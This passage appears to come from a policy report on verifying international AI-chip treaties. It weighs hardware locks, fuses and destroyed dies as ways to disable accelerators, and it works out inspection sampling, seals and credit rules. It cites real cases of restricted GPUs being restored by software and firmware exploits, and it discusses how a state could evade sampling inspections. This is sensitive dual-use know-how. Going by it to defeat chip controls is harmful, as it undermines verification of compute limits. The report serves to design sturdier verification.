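### How close the lock is to use

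Petrie's lock was still only a design in 2026. In April, Ansari placed hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack a working prototype. Control by several parties was in the less developed "speculative" category. One open question was what should happen if a party did not respond to a request for a signature.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the controls would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would become common sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Most of today's accelerators would have worn out or become obsolete by then. Owners could not add the controls to existing chips, because the controls are part of the silicon.

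Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware lock that would use the security hardware already in current chips. It could be ready sooner, but Petrie concedes that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat it at a single point. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported from a workshop of specialists that protecting any such mechanism against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, still needed research.

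### Is a locked chip converted or merely inactive?

A locked chip arguably counts as converted because its owner cannot use the locked capability. A powered-off accelerator needs only electricity to start again, whereas a locked one also needs a license. If the other party has to sign that license, the owner has less control over restoration than the US Air Force has over its converted B-52s, which it can restore with its own parts and technicians. A locked chip could meet New START's standard of confirmed incapability if inspectors had checked its design.

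The lock would also hold up better if relations broke down. Russia could no longer examine the converted American bombers once inspections stopped. If the United States and China stopped cooperating over locked chips, neither would sign new licenses, and the chips would stay locked.

A locked chip is arguably inactive because it has lost none of its hardware. A short signed message would restore it within moments, without parts or technicians. Bombers take time to restore one by one, but anyone who stole the signing keys could unlock every chip that used them at once. The arms treaties generally kept counting weapons that were intact but out of use, including stored bombers under SALT II and empty silos under START.

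The stronger argument depends on whether anyone can still issue a license. As long as the keys exist, a locked chip is closer to a weapon in storage and should stay on the register. If every copy of a necessary key is gone, nobody can issue a license, and the chip has permanently lost whatever the lock controls. Petrie lists destruction of the keys as an attack to guard against, but the parties to a treaty could use it to complete a conversion.

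Proving that no copy of a key survives would normally be impossible. The parties could avoid this problem if each block contained two public keys, one from China and one from the United States, and required both signatures. Either country could then destroy its private key and know that no valid license would ever be issued again, even if the other country had kept its own.

The manufacturer would have to wire in separate keys for each batch of chips, as Petrie recommends to limit the damage from theft. Otherwise, destroying one key would also disable chips that the owner was entitled to use. The two countries would still have to confirm that the blocks controlled every relevant circuit and accepted no third key. They could do this only by auditing the design and taking some chips apart.

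## Which marks would meet the treaty standard, and how would inspectors check them?

A broken processor die is the only mark on an existing accelerator that clearly meets all three standards from the New START dispute: the chip cannot do the counted job now, the other side can confirm this, and the chip is hard to restore. The counted job here is helping to train a large model. The table compares a broken die with six other marks.

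| Mark | Unable to do the counted job? | Can the other side confirm it? | Hard to restore? | Remaining use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the memory removed | No | Yes, with X-rays | Fairly | Smaller models, fewer users |
| Link connectors removed | Partly | Yes, on the day of a visit | No | Any model that fits on one chip |
| Fuse that cuts off a circuit | Yes, if it cuts off enough | Only with the maker's drawings and some destroyed samples | Probably | Depends on the circuit |
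| Fuse that records a setting | Yes, until somebody gets around it | Poorly | No | Depends on the setting |
| Signed report alone | No | Only by trusting the maker | Nothing to restore | Everything |
| License lock | Yes, while locked | Only by auditing the design and the factory | No, unless a required key is gone | Whatever the lock leaves running |
| Destroyed die | Yes | Yes, by eye | Impossible | None |

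The verdicts on memory and links were close. A chip with half its memory can still train as part of a large cluster, so removing memory fails the first standard no matter how easily inspectors can count the missing stacks. Removing the connectors hinders training more, but the owner can undo it with a new board and may have good repair instructions. *All GB/s without FLOPS* reports that the CMP 170HX mining card's board is so similar to an A100's that leaked A100 circuit diagrams helped to fix a broken card. "Partly" is a judgment, since the harm done by a slow host link depends on the training method.

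The two kinds of fuse look alike to an inspector. The "no" for a fuse that records a setting is well supported, because owners restored the mining card. Other factory limits have failed too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports a firmware exploit that removed a half-speed limit on AI arithmetic and doubled the peak rate of the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The "probably" for a fuse that cuts off a circuit is a judgment based on how such a fuse works. The "fairly" for memory and the whole row for the license lock, which exists only as a design, are also judgments.

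Judgments about how hard a restriction is to undo can go out of date quickly. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) described cracking NVIDIA's drivers, one way to recover the mining card's full speed, as legally risky and technically demanding. About a year later, owners could download free software that restored most of that speed.

### What 100,000 restored cards would add

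Suppose a country declared 100,000 cards like the CMP 170HX, and inspectors accepted them as permanently restricted. At the speed measured on the original card, the cards would have the computing capacity of about 4,200 H100s. With the free software, they would have the capacity of about 17,000, so the owner would gain the equivalent of nearly 13,000 H100s without buying any chips.

The result depends mainly on which restoration method the owner has:

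| State of the cards | 16-bit operations per second, per card | H100-equivalents per 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| As sold, measured | 42 trillion | 4,200 |
| As sold, with specially written programs | 50 trillion | 5,100 |
| Restored by software, measured (FP16 format) | 163 trillion | 16,500 |
| Restored by software, measured (BF16 format) | 171 trillion | 17,300 |
| After the hardware attack, calculated | 358 trillion | 36,200 |

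The second row uses the figure from *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* for programs that avoid the slowed instruction. The software results come from *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, where the eight rented cards differed by less than 2.5 percent. Eight cards are a small sample for a claim about 100,000, but even if one in ten could not be restored, the country would still have about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

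Using the restored cards' theoretical maximum speed, as the H100's rating does, would give about 20,400.

The restored cards would be less useful for training than 17,000 H100s because their connection to the host computer is still very slow. But the software also gives them eight times as much usable memory, which would raise the stock from the equivalent of 10,000 H100s to 80,000 when measured by memory.

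### How many chips inspectors would have to test

Inspectors could not examine every card closely. Avenhaus and Canty describe the usual solution, in which the owner reports its stocks and an inspector with limited time checks a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the converted chips has been restored and inspectors test *n* of them, then:

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Each test has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is still disabled, and the owner avoids detection only if every test does. If a test detects only a fraction *q* of the restored chips it examines, its probability of finding one falls from *f* to *q* × *f*.

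| Share of chips restored | Share of those the test recognizes | Chips tested | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | All | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | All | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1% | Half | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | Half | 600 | 95% |

The last two rows assume that the test misses restored chips by chance. An owner who knows the test would choose a restoration method that it always misses. Then *q* would be zero and repeating the test would not help, so inspectors would do better to add a second kind of test.

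To choose *n*, the parties must first decide how large a violation matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets this threshold at a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency calculates the probability of finding at least one defective item if an owner has taken that much. They also found that an exact formula never needs more samples than the agency's approximate one, and saves at most three.

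A chip treaty could base its significant quantity on the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Exceeding that limit would take 93 restored cards, and inspectors would need to test about 3,200 of the 100,000 converted cards to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Only 21 restored cards would exceed the draft's memory limit, so the same chance of finding one would take about 13,000 tests. If the 93 cards were hidden among a million converted ones, inspectors would need about 32,000 tests instead of 3,200, so large stocks of weak converted chips would take far more testing to police.

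Converted chips would also differ in computing power. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the agency's assumption that all items in a group hold the same amount of material, and considers a cheater who empties as few items as possible. A chip owner could cheat in a similar way by restoring the most powerful chips first. Suppose the 100,000 converted chips included 5,000 disabled H100s, and the owner fully restored 100 of them. Testing a random sample of 300 chips from the whole stock would give inspectors a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. If they treated the H100s as a separate group, testing 149 of them would raise that chance to 95 percent. The owner would have to restore nearly 600 mining cards to get the same capacity as the 100 H100s.

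### Chips that are not on the list

The formula applies only to chips that inspectors could select. If an owner declares 100,000 converted chips and keeps 5,000 working ones in an undeclared building, inspectors could test every declared chip without finding a violation.

The larger the share of a country's chips that a treaty disables, the more the undeclared ones matter. Suppose a country agrees to disable 90 percent of its chips but leaves 5 percent of its stock off the list. If it disables 90 percent of the chips it declares, 14.5 percent of its original stock will still work, which is 45 percent more than the 10 percent the treaty intended.

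Finding those chips takes production and sales records, informants and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI located facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, though it focused on large sites. They also argue that if new chips are tracked from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors tracking chips over looking for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. If converted chips left the register, tracking would be harder, because an owner could claim that a newly discovered chip was one it had converted years before.

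Whistleblowers could help expose both hidden and restored chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but notes that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Restoring thousands of cards by hand would involve many technicians, while installing software on them might involve only a few.

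### A workable procedure

If an owner wanted to convert 10,000 accelerators in its own data centers, the two sides would first have to agree on the method, including which circuit it disables, which tools it uses and what the manufacturer must disclose. Unlike New START, a chip treaty should give no credit until the other side, or a neutral panel, has accepted the method.

The owner would then convert a small batch as a demonstration and give some of the chips to the other side's engineers, who would try to restore them. The engineers would have an incentive to report a success, since it would justify rejecting the method. A failure would be weaker evidence than a success, because a longer attempt might still work. The mining card's restrictions lasted almost five years, so six months of attacks might not have broken them.

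Next, the parties would record each chip's serial number. An owner can fake a number, so inspectors should also keep an X-ray image or a close photograph of small manufacturing irregularities, which are harder to copy. They could then seal the server case. A recent IAEA seal, made of aluminum and polycarbonate, needs no tools or battery and has an etched pattern that makes it hard to replace without being noticed. At eight chips per server, 10,000 chips would need 1,250 seals. The owner would have to open some cases for repairs, and inspectors would then check and reseal those servers.

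Seals and cameras reduce how often nuclear inspectors have to remeasure material, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They would also reduce how often inspectors have to recheck a chip whose links or memory had been removed, because restoring the chip means opening the case. They would help little if the chip were restricted only by firmware, which its owner could change without touching the seal.

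Inspectors would choose which chips to examine, and the owner would learn their serial numbers only when it was too late to swap the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a similar inspection for chips that are still allowed to train models. The inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads its activity logs and looks for physical tampering. Confirming the serial number also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. If the owner cannot present a chip for inspection, a treaty should count it as restored.

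Physical inspection would also back up signed reports. According to the same paper, most hardware attacks on a chip's security features leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. The reversible software fix for the mining card is an exception. To detect such a fix, inspectors would need signed reports of the settings the software changes, taken at random times between visits.

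Inspectors would use several tests. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* shows how to combine any number of measurement methods, each with its own accuracy and effort, into one plan with a guaranteed chance of detection. For chips, inspectors might speed-test thousands, X-ray a few hundred and destroy a few dozen. The IAEA already uses laboratory analysis that consumes part of a sample. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty of this analysis at 0.1 to 1 percent, compared with 1 to 10 percent for tests that leave the item intact.

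Destroying 30 of the 10,000 chips would cost less than $1 million at the 2025 price of a working H100. Inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner who had faked 10 percent of the conversions, but only a 26 percent chance if the owner had faked 1 percent. Destructive tests would therefore mainly be useful for confirming that the owner had applied the agreed method to the batch as a whole.

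Repeat visits would make up for small samples. At 300 tests a visit, inspectors would have a 26 percent chance of catching an owner who had restored 0.1 percent of the chips. Over ten visits in a year, the number New START allowed at bases, the chance would rise to 95 percent if the chips stayed restored throughout. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 3,000 tests would take about three inspectors, or more if the tests involved X-rays and dissection.

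False alarms could be as common as real violations. If one disabled chip in 1,000 had been restored, the 3,000 tests a year would find about three restored chips. If the test also wrongly flagged one disabled chip in 1,000, it would produce about three false alarms a year. Inspectors would have to send every flagged chip for a more accurate test before accusing anyone.

The time between visits has to be shorter than the time needed to restore a dangerous number of chips and train a model on them. That would be hard to achieve for cards that can be restored with new software alone.

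### The owner's trade secrets

An owner could object that inspectors would learn too much. They would enter data centers that hold valuable models. They would also X-ray chips, take some apart, and need drawings showing what each fuse does.

The owner's models and data are the easiest to protect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests moving the selected chips to a neutral site after the owner removes the servers' storage, so inspectors never enter the data center. Inspectors checking a conversion also don't need to know what the chip was used for, so the owner could erase everything on it first.

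Dissecting a commercially sold chip would reveal little that a rival could not learn by buying one. The objection that dissection would reveal secrets is more serious for chips that a company designs for its own use and never sells.

Drawings and fuse lists are the hardest to share, partly because they could help somebody attack chips still in service. Inspectors might not have to see them directly. A computer that both sides had examined could compare a scan of the dissected chip with the confidential design and report only whether they matched. Baker and colleagues list this comparison and tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved research problems.

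If a manufacturer decides that even this reveals too much, the owner should keep its chips in the count or destroy them, because the other side cannot be expected to accept a conversion it is not allowed to check. Baker and colleagues point out that states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That would be unfair to a company with real secrets, so the treaty should state in advance what the owner must disclose to get credit for a conversion.

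### Counting part of a converted chip

A treaty could also reduce the count for a converted chip instead of removing it. Let *C* be the chip's present capacity, *R* its capacity if restored, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1 that the parties agree on:

counted capacity = *C* + *w* × (*R* − *C*)

The 100,000 mining cards count as 4,200 H100-equivalents at a weight of 0, 10,600 at a weight of 0.5, and 17,000 at a weight of 1. START I used a similar convention when it assigned bombers fixed numbers of warheads.

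The owner would get some credit for a useful but imperfect conversion, and would have a reason to choose methods that are harder to reverse, because those methods would be given a lower weight. The other side would risk less if it misjudged a method. With a weight of 0.5, fully restoring the mining cards would put the country 6,400 H100-equivalents above its declared total, compared with 12,800 if the treaty counted only the cards' present capacity.

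The argument against using a weight is that nobody can measure it. Either no one knows how to restore chips of a given design, or someone does and can restore nearly all of them. A weight based on the probability of restoration would average these two outcomes and be wrong in both. Negotiators setting the weight in 2025 would probably have chosen a low one for the mining card, and would also have underestimated *R*, which more than doubled between the software fix and the hardware attack.

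A weight of 1 is the safest starting point. The owner would get credit for circuits that are physically gone, because removing them reduces *R* as well as *C*, but not for circuits that are only switched off. The parties could lower the weight for a method that had survived several years of serious attack, and raise it for every chip of that design as soon as anybody demonstrated a restoration. An owner might then suddenly exceed the limit without having broken any rule, so it would need time, perhaps a year, to destroy or surrender enough chips to comply. Owners would dislike that uncertainty, but without such a rule the other side would bear the risk that disabled chips could be restored.
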